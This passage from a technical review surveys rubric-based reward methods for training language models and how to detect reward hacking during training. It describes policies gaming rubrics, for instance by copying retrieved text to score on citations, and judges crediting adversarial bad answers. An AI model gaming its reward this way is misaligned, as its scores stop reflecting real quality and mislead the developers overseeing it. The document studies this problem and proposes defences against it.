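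The team also trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 32.4% for the next-best method. For Qwen3-4B, the lead was only 0.3 points. These scores are for finished policies, so they don't show whether the training reward kept tracking an independent score for longer. The lead remained after corrections for length and style, which is indirect evidence of less hacking.

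Even a repaired rubric may give a bad answer most of the marks. RubricArmor weights all criteria equally, and its rubrics averaged only 4.66 criteria on one benchmark. With five criteria, the Paris answer would fail only the factual one and score 0.8, unless failing that criterion overrode the others.

### Robust Rubric Rewards: training the judge and checking values with code

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei, focuses on the judge instead. The policy, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, answers questions about images. If code can check a criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the answer, such as a time or an object's coordinates, and code compares it with the correct one. The model doesn't receive the correct value when extracting, so it can't copy it. For the other criteria, the model compares the answer with a written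 reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1. It never receives the image, because it might work out the solution itself and credit an answer that didn't state it. An answer that fails an essential criterion gets no reward.

The team trained this judge on 18,251 examples that several frontier models had labelled. Its accuracy on individual criteria rose from 71.7% to 95.0%. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 94.3%, so a developer could probably skip reinforcement learning for the judge. The test labels also came from frontier models, so the 95.0% figure measures agreement with those models.

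For a harder test, the team wrote 1,000 deliberately bad answers, 250 in each of four categories. The table shows how often the judge wrongly gave credit in the two most difficult categories.

| Judge | Accuracy, ordinary answers | False credit, no final answer | False credit, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Given the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Nothing withheld | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
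| No check by code | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The version without code was the most accurate on ordinary answers but gave more false credit to bad ones. A developer who compared judges only on ordinary answers would have picked it. The smaller differences could be noise. Even the full method gave false credit to 18.0% of the adversarial cases, so a policy could still find many bad answers that earn credit.

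The baseline for policy training was a reward that checks only the final answer. On three training datasets, it raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. The rubric reward reached 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, a modest improvement over the baseline on all three datasets. The team chose each method's best checkpoint using the same 15 benchmarks, so both sets of scores are somewhat inflated.

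### Revising the criteria during a run

A rubric written before training can't cover every habit a policy will develop. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) updates the criteria while training an eight-billion-parameter research agent. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes criteria for each prompt from web search results, and these remain in use throughout. At every step it also reads the policy's latest answers and adds new criteria. Positive ones reward strengths the list doesn't yet cover, while negative ones penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to score well on citations. The code then removes added criteria on which all the answers score the same and, of the rest, keeps those whose scores vary most.

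Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, though fixed criteria would probably have produced some of this large gain. The pruning rule can also remove a criterion that is still needed. Once the policy stops copying, every answer passes the criterion against copying, so the spread in scores falls to zero and the code removes that criterion. Copying could then return until GPT-4.1 detects it again. Keeping old prohibitions and rechecking them occasionally would take little extra work.

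Shan and Shao place DR Tulu alongside systems that also train the model that writes or applies the criteria. RLCER trains one model to write both criteria and answers. EvoLM alternates between training the policy and the rubric writer in fixed-length phases. Rubric-ARM alternates between training the rubric writer and the judge, using preference labels as an outside reference. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates the policy and the rubric writer at every step. For the same number of rollouts, this takes about 80 calls to an outside judge, compared with 32 for fixed criteria.

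Fixed phases can leave the policy training on scores that no longer distinguish its answers. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained Qwen3-8B in EvoLM's way, 44% of groups had identical scores by step 1,000, up from 29% at step 800. Their own system, RACE, switches to training the rubric writer when too many groups have high, nearly equal scores, and switches back when the rubric writer stops improving. It takes two answers that the old rubric barely separated and rewards a new rubric by

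(new score gap) / max(old score gap, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1,

where a positive gap means that the answer the old rubric preferred still wins.

RACE beat the best fixed schedule on all eight tasks. But its formula rewards a rubric for widening the old gap between two answers, whether or not the old preference was right. If the answers had tied, a tie-breaking rule picks the "better" one, and the formula rewards the rubric writer for agreeing with an arbitrary choice. Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops and drifting criteria in systems like these. *EvoRubric* (2026), a separate system despite its name, limits the risk by leaving unchanged the original criteria, the grader and the model that vets new criteria.

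### What a revision does to the reward curve and the value model

Suppose a policy meets 80% of a prompt's five criteria on average, and the developer adds five more that it meets 20% of the time. The reward drops from 0.80 to 0.50 although the policy hasn't changed. DR Tulu's pruning has a similar effect because it removes criteria that every answer meets.

To measure progress across a revision, a developer can save some answers from before and after it and score both sets under both versions. The results might look like this:

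| Answers | Old criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 100 steps later | 0.78 | 0.62 |

The training curve would fall from 0.80 to 0.62. The comparison within each column is fair, and the columns show a clear gain on the new criteria and a slight loss on the old ones.

GRPO only needs the rubric version to be the same within each group, so if answers finish at different times, the code should store a version number with the group.

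In PPO, the value model becomes outdated when the criteria change. It still predicts 0.80 when answers now average 0.50, so an above-average answer that scores 0.70 gets an advantage of about −0.10, and training pushes the policy away from it. Standardising advantages over the batch removes the error only if every prompt's score shifts by the same amount. A developer can pause policy updates for a few batches while the value model learns the new scores. Giving the value model the criteria as input should also help, though it would still need to learn how hard the new criteria are to meet.

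### Are written criteria easier to repair?

Written criteria make some exploits easier to diagnose and correct. Mahmoud and colleagues could identify the kinds of criteria their judge misapplied because the judge gave a separate verdict on each one, while a standard reward model gives only an overall score. DR Tulu's negative criteria and SALMON's rules against self-praise also changed the reward without new human comparisons.

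A list of criteria lets the policy learn which points are easiest to gain, even if it never sees the text. Naming an item was worth 7.3 points only because the rubric scored it separately. Editing the criteria also doesn't fix every cause of exploitation. A new criterion can fill an omission, but a weak judge may misapply it, and in a weighted sum an answer can break it and make up the points elsewhere. Someone also has to notice the exploit before they can write a criterion against it.

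These experiments compare rubrics with other rubrics or with exact checks, so they can't show whether a standard reward model would have been harder to exploit. Singhal and colleagues' length experiments give little reason to assume it would have been. The evidence supports the claim that written criteria make a known exploit easier to correct, but not that they make exploits rarer.

### Checks during a run

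The most useful check is a held-out judge from a different model family. Having it grade the same answers with and without the rubric helps find the cause. If it scores the answers much lower than the training judge does with the same rubric, the training judge is probably misapplying the rubric. If it gives similar scores with the rubric but rates older answers higher without it, the criteria probably leave something out.

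Using a held-out judge needn't be expensive. Yang and colleagues ran theirs every 20 steps, and it cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge. A run with 512 answers per step needs 10,240 training judgements over 20 steps. Having the held-out judge grade 100 extra answers in that period adds about 20% to the judging bill, and 300 adds about 59%.

Held-out judges can disagree badly, though. In science, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. People therefore need to read some answers too, ideally from early and late checkpoints without knowing which is which. A random sample of 50 has a 99% chance of including at least one example of a habit that appears in 10% of answers. High-scoring answers and ones on which the judges disagree are also worth adding.

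Software can help choose which parts of the training logs to inspect. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares answers across the logs, without access to the hidden bonus. It found the start of hacking in all six test runs, with errors that totaled 120 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed hacking in three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

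A KL penalty is of limited help because it discourages improvement as well as exploitation. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a coefficient of 0.04 restored the score on the physicians' criteria only by keeping the policy close to the untrained model, so it also lost the gains in coverage. Mahmoud and colleagues used 0.01 and still saw extensive hacking.

Early stopping works if the signal to stop comes from outside the training reward. With the weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' training reward ended each run at or near its peak, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Checks also need to start early. In one set of medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

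If a held-out judge costs too much, the policy's own probabilities can provide a stopping signal. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how likely the same policy was to write those answers without it:

gap = average per token of [ log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric) ].

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write unaided what it would write when shown the rubric. In medical runs with the weak judge and policies of three sizes, stopping training when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the best score from the reference judges, while stopping when the training reward peaked lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. But the gap measures the policy only against the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even in the medical run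 where judges without the rubric preferred the original model.
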